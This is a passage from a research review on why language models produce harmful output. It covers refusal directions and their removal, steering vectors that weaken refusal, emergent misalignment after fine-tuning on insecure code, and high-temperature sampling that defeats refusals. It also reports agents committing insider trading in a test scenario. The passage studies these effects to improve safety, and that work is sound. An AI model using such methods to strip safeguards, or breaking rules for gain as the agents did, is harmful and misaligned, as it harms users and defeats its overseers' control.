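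The best evidence that the character stays the same is that the rest of the model's behaviour hardly changed. In the largest model of each of the five families, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The edited Llama 3 8B's answers to a sample of ordinary requests, such as listing foods native to Mexico, were practically indistinguishable from the original model's and often identical. When the researchers asked the edited model which of several requests it would refuse, it still picked out the harmful ones, even though it no longer refused such requests in practice, and its reasons made little sense.

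This evidence is incomplete, however, because Arditi and colleagues did not ask the kind of open question about values or ambitions that researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. Even a malicious character would be unlikely to reveal much in a list of Mexican foods. Scores did change consistently on one test, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. They fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. The researchers suggest that scores fell because some of the questions, such as those on conspiracies and stereotypes, come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

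The direction also exists before safety training. In four models that the researchers checked, the base version's activations pointed along it for harmful instructions but not for harmless ones, although base models do not refuse. Safety training seems to have connected an existing representation, perhaps of harm or danger, to refusal. The selection view relies on a similar finding about persona vectors, so finding a direction before safety training does not by itself favour either view.

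### Later work on refusal

Later studies have confirmed that refusal is easy to remove, but they suggest that more than a single direction can control it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares several newer open models with their predecessors and finds that removing refusal has not become uniformly harder. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal.

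Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions from 11 sets of prompts. Ten sets contained prompts that models should decline, such as requests for help with crime, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The other contained prompts that models wrongly decline. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them made the models refuse more prompts of every kind. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of prompts in the sets unrelated to safety. A single direction can therefore control refusal well without being the whole mechanism.

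A single refusal direction may not be a good control in every model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that in small Qwen models the decision to refuse is spread over several directions, and that adding one of them back under a strong jailbreak restored no refusals.

Other work distinguishes refusing a request from recognising that it is harmful. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models have separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that the two directions are almost at right angles in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, with a cosine similarity of 0.16.

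If an intervention makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless, the assistant can help with it while its values stay intact. If the model represents the request as harmful and helps anyway, one could argue that its character has become more callous. For that argument to hold, its answers to unrelated questions would also have to be callous.

### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

If refusal is this fragile, we would expect people to break it by accident sometimes. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B with two steering vectors that a developer might use. The first was meant to stop models refusing innocent requests. They built it from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply. The second was meant to make models answer in JSON, a structured data format. They built it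 from harmless queries with and without an instruction to use JSON.

Both vectors had their intended effects. In Gemma, for instance, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON answers from 69% to 81%. But both vectors also made all three models comply more often with a set of 400 harmful requests. Llama 3's compliance rate rose from 2% to 38.5% with the compliance vector, and Llama 2's rose from 0% to 11.5% with the JSON vector. The JSON result is more informative because the compliance vector was built to suppress refusals, while the JSON vector was not designed to affect them. The increases also made the models easier to jailbreak. The ICML abstract of *Steering Externalities* extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

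The measured size of the effect, and how safe the model appears before steering, depend heavily on which model judges the responses. On another set of harmful prompts, the compliance vector cut Llama 3's refusals from 25% to 11% according to one judge model, and from 86% to 30% according to another.

Xiong and colleagues looked for both mechanisms. The KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models peaked in the first few tokens, especially on harmful requests. KL divergence does not show which tokens gained probability, but in sample answers, helpful or JSON-style openings replaced refusals. The researchers also plotted the activations for harmful and harmless prompts in two dimensions and drew a boundary between them. Steering moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side with the compliance vector and 58.2% with the JSON vector. The plotting method distorts distances,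 and the researchers call the boundary only illustrative, so these percentages should not count as measurements of what the model detects.

A harmless steering vector $v$ could make refusal fail. Suppose the model refuses when a harm score $w^{\top}x$ passes some threshold. Adding $\alpha v$ to $x$ changes the score by $\alpha\,w^{\top}v$. If $v$ points even slightly against $w$, a large enough positive $\alpha$ moves some harmful requests below the threshold, even if $v$ was chosen for an unrelated purpose.

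In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this geometric idea on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built contrastive vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied them at several strengths. In their most striking example, the self-awareness vector raised Qwen 14B's harmful compliance from 4% to 42% without a jailbreak.

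That example seems extreme. Li and colleagues say that shifts without a jailbreak were typically under 15 points. A follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), reports an average rise of only 5.2 points for the same model at the strongest setting, across three vectors including self-awareness. The two studies used different judges, which may explain some of the difference.

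For each steering vector, Li and colleagues calculated how quickly harmful compliance rose with steering strength, and compared this rate with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. Without jailbreaks, the similarity explained between 61% and 92% of the variation in this rate, depending on the model. Vectors pointing against the refusal direction raised compliance, and those pointing along it lowered it. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights made models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. If harmful compliance were a sign of a nastier character, this vector should have made models refuse less.

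Overlap with the refusal direction predicts which contrastive vectors are dangerous much better than it explains why. Each of these regressions uses only nine vectors, and a correlation does not show that the overlap causes the harm. Removing the refusal component from the vectors shrank the shifts without jailbreaks by only 6% to 25%. Overlap also does not easily explain why Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors, which were not designed to overlap with refusal, raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%.

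Li and Kasneci had more success when they used an optimisation procedure to find the harmful component. Across direct requests and several jailbreaks, steering raised Qwen 14B's average harmful compliance from 9.0% to 26.8%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors lowered it to 18.8%, and removing the learned direction lowered it to 7.5%. The vectors kept about 88% of their intended effect on this model and all of it on two others. The procedure explicitly rewarded refusal openings, so it is unsurprising that it restored them. But the results also show that a vector's effects on a trait and on refusal are largely separable, as the view requires.

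### Hostile answers to harmless questions

The main difficulty with this view is that a failure of refusal can only change how the model responds to requests it would otherwise have refused. If its answers to harmless questions turn hostile, something else must have changed.

The clearest case is Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models, which typically still refused openly harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' helpful-only GPT-4o was nearly the opposite, since it rarely refused but showed no general malice.

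A defender of the view could reply that safety training also suppresses hostile remarks in ordinary conversation, and that sampling settings, steering and fine-tuning might weaken this restraint as well as refusal. But then the model must already have tended to make hostile remarks, and the explanation starts to resemble the selection view. In its simple form, the refusal view explains harmful compliance well but doesn't explain unprompted misalignment.

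### Predictions for sampling, steering and fine-tuning

If this view is right, raising the sampling temperature should increase harmful compliance mainly by changing the first few tokens. Raising it only for those tokens should work nearly as well as raising it throughout, and models with deeper safety training should be less affected. The harmful answers should still sound like the usual assistant. Harmless questions should get ordinary answers, or garbled ones at very high temperatures, but not coherent, hostile ones.

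If this view is right, a steering vector's effect on harmful compliance should depend on how much it disrupts refusal, whatever the vector is meant to represent. A vector for neat formatting could be more dangerous than one for rudeness. Hostile answers to harmless questions should appear only when the experimenter adds a hostile trait, not when steering only weakens refusal.

On this view, fine-tuning on a few examples of compliance with harmful requests should be enough to undo refusal, with the largest changes at the start of the answer, as Qi and colleagues found. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice should at most make a model refuse less often. The view gives no reason to expect the model to insult users or praise tyrants in response to unrelated questions.

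## The view that the intervention creates the behaviour

On the third view, the intervention creates the harmful behaviour. Strong steering disrupts the model's calculations, or fine-tuning on bad examples teaches it something new, and people then read a character into the result. The selection and refusal views instead trace harmful output to something the model had before the intervention.

### Activations outside the normal range

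Steering can put a model into states that ordinary text never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared natural activations with edited ones for three common editing methods, including mean-difference vectors and sparse autoencoders. With all three, the edited activations differed from natural ones by more than natural ones differ among themselves. Some of these differences are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. Others activate pathways that the model does not normally use, although the researchers demonstrated this only in artificial examples.

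*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how such a pathway can mislead a researcher. Suppose one neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while a second neuron could affect the output but always stays at zero. A researcher takes two inputs on which the first neuron differs by $d$, and copies that difference along the direction halfway between the two neurons. The edit adds

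$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}d\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}d/2\\d/2\end{pmatrix}$$

The second neuron is now active for the first time, so the output changes. The researcher may conclude that the model uses this direction to represent the difference between the inputs, when the edit created the effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a direction of this kind that cut one measure of a language model's output by 46.7%, while replacing the whole layer's activations changed it by only 8%.

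No ordinary text activates a pathway that is dormant in this sense, so it differs from a latent persona, which the right text can bring out. If steering makes a model hostile through such a pathway, the hostility is very weak evidence of how the model might behave in use.

The risk should grow with the strength of the steering. Natural activations seem to lie on curved surfaces, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) finds that steering in a straight line gives less natural output than steering along the curve. *Why Steering Works* (2026) uses a similar idea to explain why models lose capability under stronger steering.

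### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a steering vector that works well need not be the model's own representation of a trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small pushes, where the effect on the logits $o$ is roughly linear:

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

Here $o_0$ is the output without steering, and the matrix $J$ gives the change in each logit for a small change in each entry of the activation vector. If some vector $n$ has no effect on the logits, so that $Jn = 0$, then $J(v + cn) = Jv$ for any number $c$. Adding any multiple of $n$ to $v$ therefore produces the same behaviour as $v$ alone.

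For example, suppose activations have only two entries, and later layers use the first and ignore the second. Adding (3, 0) then has the same effect as adding (3, −40), although the two vectors are almost at right angles. If a researcher found the second vector and named it "politeness", the name would refer mostly to the entry that later layers ignore.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. Adding random directions at right angles to each vector changed how strongly the text showed the trait by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, and the researchers treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. They also extracted each vector by two methods. The two versions had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects on the trait scores differed by less than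 0.27 standard deviations.

These tests are less convincing than the proof. Adding a vector perpendicular to the steering vector, and of the same length, often changed the logits about as much as steering did. For truthfulness in Qwen, the shifts were 118 and 113. The perpendicular vectors clearly affected the output, but in ways that the trait classifiers did not measure. If two nearly opposite sentiment vectors give similar scores, it may be because neither changes sentiment much.

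The proof still limits what a successful steering experiment can establish. If adding a vector makes a model write cruel text, some part of that vector causes the effect, but the vector as a whole may not be how the model represents cruelty. This limit does not show that steering created the cruelty, because the part that has the effect works through connections the model already had.

### Persona-model collapse

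For fine-tuning, the best evidence of damage comes from *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026). Costa and Vicente distinguish between harmful training that might shift the Assistant towards a darker character while leaving the model's ability to play other characters intact, and harmful training that might damage that ability, so that the model no longer keeps its characters distinct and consistent. They call the second possibility persona-model collapse, and they think both can happen together.

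The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3.5 397B, each in three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and a control fine-tuned in the same way on secure code. Every version played 100 personas, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each persona answered 30 questions about moral values, including whether all children need to learn respect for authority, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers asked each persona every question ten times at a temperature of 0.1, which gave about 30,000 ratings per version.

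They then calculated two scores from the ratings. For persona $p$ and question $q$, let $\mu_{pq}$ be the mean of the ten ratings and $\sigma_{pq}$ their standard deviation. Then

$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q}\operatorname{sd}_p(\mu_{pq}), \qquad R = \left(\frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p,q}\sigma_{pq}\right)^{-1}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the sets of personas and questions. Susceptibility, $S$, is high when different personas give different answers. Robustness, $R$, is high when the same persona gives the same answer every time.

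| Measure | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o ratings at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Mean KL divergence from the original models' ratings | 0.19 bits | 0.57 bits | 2.03 bits |
| Mean change in robustness | – | −60% | −75% |
| GPT-4o persona-question pairs (of 3,000) whose ratings varied by 4 points or more | 0 | 2 | 109 |

After training on insecure code, the models gave more extreme answers and contradicted themselves more often. Their susceptibility also rose by 70% on average. GPT-4o had similar results on a second questionnaire, about personality, where its susceptibility rose by 88% after training on insecure code and by 1% after training on secure code.

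General loss of ability does not explain this. None of the four models did detectably worse on a broad test of knowledge. All three versions of GPT-4o also got 300 out of 300 on a simple task that required the same kind of one-number reply.

Two further results suggest more than a shift towards a villain. The researchers had the original GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 play eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a corrupt gang enforcer. These characters gave low ratings to care and fairness. The insecure-code models, answering as themselves, kept those ratings high and raised most of the others, which is not what a straightforward villain would do. (A manipulative one might, since it would claim to care.)

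The other result comes from Qwen3's activations while it read 1,000 persona descriptions. The researchers estimated how many directions the personas varied along, using the participation ratio

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If the variance is spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio is ten. Moving every persona equally far towards evil would leave it unchanged. At the final layer, the ratio for the insecure-code model was 10.5% below the original's, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the gap was only half a point, and the researchers had just one training run of each kind.

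The controls also show that ordinary fine-tuning caused much of the damage. Training on secure code alone reduced the models' robustness by 60%, so harmful content accounts for only the remaining 15 percentage points of the loss. With gentler training on bad medical, financial and sports advice, susceptibility rose by only 4–16%. The word "collapse" is also debatable. Higher susceptibility means that the personas' average answers moved further apart, whereas one might expect a model that had lost its characters to make them all sound alike. Costa and Vicente interpret this as the characters becoming cruder.

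The study provides good evidence that harmful fine-tuning damages role-play, but it does not show that this damage causes hostile answers. The models with larger rises in susceptibility were also more misaligned, though either change could have caused the other, or the same training could have caused both.

### New behaviour learned from the examples

Fine-tuning could also create bad behaviour without damaging the model, by teaching it something that carries over to similar questions. To test this, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of 822 real chatbot prompts was from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting the training data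 in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average even though the content stayed the same. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) similarly finds that misalignment spreads easily to new subjects but drops sharply when the kind of task changes.

These results fit ordinary learning better than a complete switch to an evil character, which should be evil about everything. Li, Dai and colleagues also found almost no link, on average, between distance and harm in models told to be evil in a prompt. But the correlation differed greatly between models. It was 0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where it was as strong as after fine-tuning. The results also do not explain why bad code should teach hostility. Nor does the distance effect rule out selection, because a selected character could appear more strongly on prompts that resemble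 its training.

### Mistakes in judging misalignment

Some apparent misalignment may come from the way researchers score answers. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post from a class project at Georgia Tech, describes what happened when students fine-tuned the small model Qwen3 4B on ordinary datasets and scored it with the usual judge prompt. The judge reported misalignment, but when the students read the answers, they found other explanations for many of them:

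- A model trained on fiction answered a novice's question about scuba diving alone with a long, rambling, sarcastic monologue. It had carried a story-telling style into a serious conversation.
- Models trained to produce database queries or JSON gave replies in those formats to people who had asked for neither.
- A customer-support model told a user that it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The advice is dangerous, but the students attribute it to lost knowledge of electricity.

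The students then gave the judge a description of the training data and told it to count only a general change in character. The rates fell, but a little misalignment remained for some kinds of question. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses a similar rule, counting an answer only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. Without this rule, a model trained on risky financial advice would seem broadly misaligned whenever it gave risky advice about making money quickly.

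Jan Betley, who led the original study of emergent misalignment, replied to the students that he had checked the study's judge by hand for GPT-4o and had told it to label stray code separately. He thinks these errors matter little for establishing whether the effect exists, but a lot for comparing its size between models.

The measured rate of misalignment can vary widely with the choice of judge. *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* reports a test in which three judges scored the same 400 answers from a model trained on risky financial advice. GPT-4o labelled 9.85% of them misaligned, GPT-OSS 5.75% and Llama 3.1 8B 0.50%. A hand check of 100 difficult cases found that GPT-4o was usually correct when it labelled an answer misaligned and that it missed some misaligned ones, so the lowest figure is not necessarily right.

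### How well the replies hold up

The simplest reply is that many misaligned answers are coherent. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which small fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of their answers were coherent. Wang and colleagues also used a stricter grader than the original and checked samples by hand. A little harmless training reverses the misalignment, which would be surprising if the first round had done serious damage. These findings rule out the idea that emergent misalignment is just garbled text, but a model can also learn new behaviour and express it coherently. Damage may still explain some weaker cases, since Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became both mildly misaligned and mildly incoherent after a few steps of training on harmless human-written data.

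Another reply is that traits transfer between models. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) could not extract an "evil" vector from GPT-OSS 20B because the model refused to write the examples. A vector from a fine-tuned version worked in the original model, so the original could already turn that direction into evil text. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a direction moved between versions of Qwen 2.5 produced broad misalignment in 2.83% of answers, but random directions also produced it in about 1.1%.

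Transfer also has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* points out that the best-known evidence that different datasets produce the same direction comes from fine-tuned copies of one model. Li, Dai and colleagues found that directions from medical and financial advice were similar in Olmo (a cosine similarity of 0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%. This reply therefore shows that models share some mechanisms for producing harmful text, but not that every dataset brings out the same hostile character.

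The strongest reply to this view is that the directions exist before the intervention. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found working persona vectors early in pre-training, and random vectors of the same size did almost nothing. If any large disturbance were enough, the random vectors should have worked too. Non-identifiability does not undermine this result, because it concerns which vector is the right one. The claim that interventions create hostile behaviour from nothing is therefore very hard to defend. This still leaves room for the weaker claim that interventions may combine existing traits in ways the model never would on its own, damage its other characters and, with a careless judge, look more sinister than they are.

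### What damage or new learning would look like

Changing the sampling settings adds no knowledge and doesn't change the network's calculations, so on this view a high temperature can only add noise. If so, hostile sentences should become more common as the text becomes less coherent, and they should express different attitudes each time. Truncation should remove most of them along with the gibberish, and few should remain after a judge discards incoherent answers.

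If steering works by disruption, random vectors should produce about as much hostility as vectors for cruelty when both disturb the activations equally. Harm should increase as the activations move further from their normal range, and steering that stays within that range should lose most of its effect. Different ways of extracting a vector for the same trait should also produce noticeably different characters.

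If fine-tuning creates the bad behaviour, the behaviour should fade as questions become less like the training examples in subject and format. Harmless training of the same intensity should cause much of the same instability. Models should get worse at playing kind characters as well as at being a helpful assistant. Changing the villains in the pre-training text should make little difference to the behaviour.

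## What temperature and decoding bring out

Temperature affects only how text is sampled from a model's predictions, so any harmful text that appears at a high temperature must have had some probability at a lower one. The text could come from a hostile character, from the usual assistant agreeing to a bad request, or from the many strings of nonsense a model can produce.

### A refusal at two temperatures

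Suppose a model has two ways to begin its reply to a harmful request. At temperature 1, it starts with a refusing word 98% of the time and a compliant word 2% of the time, so the odds are 49 to 1 in favour of refusing. Temperature 2 replaces the odds with their square root, 7 to 1, and the refusal share falls to 87.5%. The difference matters more when someone samples repeatedly. The chance that at least one of ten answers opens without refusing is

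$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 18\%\ \text{ at } T=1, \qquad 1-0.875^{10}\approx 74\%\ \text{ at } T=2$$

Real models choose among thousands of tokens, and the formula applies to each one separately. If 20 compliant words share the 2% equally, the refusal share at temperature 2 falls to 61%. If 49 refusing words share the 98% equally, each is as likely as the single compliant word, and the refusal share stays at 98% at every temperature. A higher temperature therefore favours whichever kind of answer has more ways to begin. The example also treats all requests alike, but a model may refuse some almost every time and others only slightly more often than not. Even after a compliant opening, the model can still decline or produce gibberish.

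Still, the effect of an unusual opening tends to last, because each token the decoder draws becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. Answers that start with "Certainly" usually go on to help, so once the decoder has drawn that word, no further unlikely draw is needed, especially if safety training has mainly affected the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues found.

Models can recover from a bad start, though. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek's R1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On one set of harmful requests, 57% of responses contained unsafe reasoning, but about two in five of those still ended in a safe answer.

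### How many refusals survive

Howard and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 2,650 prompts from three test sets, of which 1,300 called for a refusal and 1,350 for an answer. They recorded each model's greedy answer to every prompt, then drew ten samples at each of three temperatures. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. A separate detector picked out incoherent text, which counted as neither a refusal nor compliance.

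At temperature 2.0, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding, with a range of 84.0% to 97.9% across models and test sets. Drawing ten samples per prompt exposed many more failures. The table gives the share of greedily refused prompts for which at least one of the ten samples was a coherent answer rather than a refusal. Its last column gives the results for refusal-gated decoding, a proposed fix.

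| Model | Temperature 1.0 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2.0 | Temperature 2.0, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

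Much of the risk is already present at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Raising the temperature to 2.0 increased the measured risk by less than half for Qwen 2.5 but almost fivefold for Llama.

The failures were concentrated on a minority of prompts. When Qwen 2.5 refused a harmful request under greedy decoding, 6.2% of its samples at temperature 2.0 were coherent answers that did not refuse. If all requests were equally likely to get such an answer, drawing ten samples per request would have produced at least one for about 47% of requests. The actual figure, over a slightly wider set of prompts, was 25.1%, so some refusals must have failed much more often than others.

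In Qwen 2.5, most of the probability that standard refusals lost at higher temperatures went to other refusals, whereas the two-word example suggests it would go to compliance. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of the model's 91 greedy refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". Across all three sets, the share of samples with a standard refusal opening fell from 72.5% at temperature 1.0 to 47.3% at temperature 2.0. About 22 of those 25 percentage points went to less common refusals, such as advising the user against the idea. Coherent answers that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%.

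Howard and colleagues also found that in Qwen 2.5, a sparse autoencoder feature associated with refusal wording was active at 48.7% of the first four token positions at temperature 1 and at 41.4% at temperature 2, while comparable control features hardly changed. The drop came from samples that departed from the usual opening. Yet in all seven models, a simple classifier could predict almost perfectly from activations at the end of the prompt whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding. The models had computed a strong tendency to refuse before generating any words, but at high temperatures the sampled words sometimes went against it.

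The survival figure makes the overall loss look larger than it was, because it leaves out prompts that a model answered under greedy decoding but refused when sampled. Across all the harmful prompts in the largest test set, the models' refusal rates were 1.2 to 9.6 points lower at temperature 2.0 than under greedy decoding. In another set, Gemma 4 E2B refused slightly more harmful prompts at temperature 2.0 than under greedy decoding. However, the judges may have counted too many answers as refusals. When three of the researchers labelled 50 answers by hand, the majority disagreed with the judges on five, all of which the judges had counted as refusals.

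### Truncation and refusal-gated decoding

High temperature alone is a poor way to get useful harmful text. With Llama 3.1's default truncation, the detector flagged 70.5% of answers as incoherent at temperature 1.5 and nearly all of them at 2.0. Howard and colleagues therefore switched that model to a different truncation rule, which kept the text coherent, so that when the model failed to refuse, its answer was readable.

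Truncation can also protect a refusal. If the decoder in the two-word example applies a temperature of 2 and then top-p with a threshold of 80%, the refusing word, at 87.5%, passes the threshold by itself, so the decoder can never draw the compliant one. Min-p with a threshold of one tenth would keep the compliant word, which is a seventh as likely as the refusing one. At temperature 1, the same rule would discard it, because it is only one forty-ninth as likely. Studies that use the same temperature but different truncation rules may therefore allow very different answers. The seven models in the table did not all use the same truncation settings either, which may explain some of the differences between them.

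Refusal-gated decoding relies on most refusals beginning in similar ways. The decoder writes the greedy answer one token at a time and compares it with a list of the model's known refusal openings. As soon as the text stops matching, the decoder discards it and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching, the decoder finishes the greedy refusal and returns it. The discarded text does not affect the new answer, so prompts that pass the check get the same range of answers as they would without it.

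Switching selected prompts to greedy decoding raised the average survival of refusals at temperature 2.0 from 91.9% to 98.3%. At least 98.1% of the prompts that the models had answered under greedy decoding still got high-temperature sampling, and the typical response time for these prompts rose by only 2.2% to 4.3%. Generating a complete greedy answer first would have nearly doubled the response time. Methods that screen prompts with a separate classifier preserved about as many refusals, but on one test set they switched up to 77% of the answered prompts to greedy decoding, which defeats the purpose of a high temperature.

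Most of the refusals the check missed began by changing the subject, disputing the request or declining in words not on the list. Only 31 of the 8,512 refusals under greedy decoding began as if the model would comply and declined later. This is further evidence that the first words of a response usually settle whether the model refuses.

The fix doesn't block harmful requests that a model grants under greedy decoding, and it preserves mistaken refusals along with correct ones. On harmless prompts, the models answered up to 8.1 points less often with the fix than with direct sampling. Anyone running their own copy of an open model can also leave the fix out.

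Other decoding methods mix in a second model's predictions, which can strengthen or undermine refusals depending on how that model was trained. Howard and colleagues tried a protective method on Llama 3.1 that comes close to testing whether temperature matters mainly at the start of an answer, as the refusal view predicts. A safety-tuned model influenced only the first two tokens, and the decoder sampled the rest at temperature 2.0. Between 98.0% and 99.7% of refusals survived, compared with about 92% under direct sampling. This is not a clean test, however, because the method made Llama much more reluctant to answer in general. It answered only 33.9% of one set of harmless prompts, down from 88.1%.

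### Rule-breaking by agents

An agent, a model that takes actions through software tools, may also break a rule without being asked to. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested how temperature affects this, using a published scenario in which the model trades stocks and has an opportunity for insider trading. A scripted history leads up to one decision, which a program can detect in the model's next message. The study ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each and no top-p truncation.

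The models behaved very differently:

- DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rule in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at temperature 0.6, after which the rate declined.
- Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% at temperature 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above, with more than half of the rise by 0.3.
- Mistral Small 3.2 broke the rule in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose.
- Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed near zero throughout.

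DeepSeek's 48-point rise is far larger than the 3 to 10 points by which repeated tests at the same temperature varied. Mistral's decline makes sense if a higher temperature makes a model's less likely action more likely. Violations would then rise in a model that usually obeys the rule and fall in one that usually breaks it. So a higher temperature does not in itself push models towards bad behaviour.

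DeepSeek's curve is harder to explain. In a single choice between two actions, raising the temperature can bring the probability of the less likely action up to 50%, but not past it or back down. The peak is close enough to 50% for chance to explain the excess, but the decline afterwards suggests that more than one choice is involved. For instance, words the model samples early in its message could change what it does at the end.

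DeepSeek's 5.3% violation rate at temperature 0 is also odd, because perfectly repeatable greedy decoding would give the same decision every time, making the rate either 0% or 100%. Small numerical differences between runs can change a close choice, and Howard and colleagues found that their own greedy decoding did not always give the same output either. One answer at temperature 0 is therefore weaker evidence of a model's settled behaviour than it might seem.

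The three models with violation rates near zero may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise this particular scenario. Libert and colleagues changed the names, tools and wording in a further 27,000 runs with these models at temperature 0.7 and saw no violations. As they point out, every version kept the structure of the original, so the runs can't show which explanation is right. The same kind of changes moved DeepSeek's violation rate by up to 70.7 points, more than temperature did. DeepSeek probably has no settled policy on insider trading for a higher temperature to disturb, since irrelevant details affect its behaviour so much.

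The scenario does not fit either measure of harm well. No user asks the agent to break the law, so the scenario does not test refusal, but the situation gives the agent a reason to break it. An agent that trades on a tip may still be the usual assistant, trying too hard to do its job. It would show a change of character only if it also behaved badly when it had nothing to gain.

### Reasoning models and weaker effects

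Reasoning models might be especially sensitive to temperature, because they sample a long chain of thought before they answer. Jiang and colleagues found that two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 became less safe at higher temperatures. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful prompts on which all five sampled responses were safe fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing the top-p and top-k thresholds made little difference.

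The share of prompts on which all five sampled answers are safe can fall even if the average answer gets no worse. Suppose a model always answers half of the prompts safely and the other half unsafely. All five answers will be safe on 50% of prompts. If each answer instead has an independent even chance of being safe, all five will be safe on only about 3% of prompts, although half of all answers are still safe. More varied sampling moves a model from the first case towards the second. This is a real risk when users can retry a prompt, but it is not a general decline in safety.

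Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same two models to decide whether to refuse before they began to reason. At a temperature of 0.6, the training cut the 7-billion-parameter model's failures to refuse a set of jailbreak prompts from 64.4% to 18.8%. Even after training, failures increased with temperature, and on those prompts they rose sharply above 0.8. The experiment leaves open whether models would fail less often at high temperatures if they had also learned to recover after a bad start.

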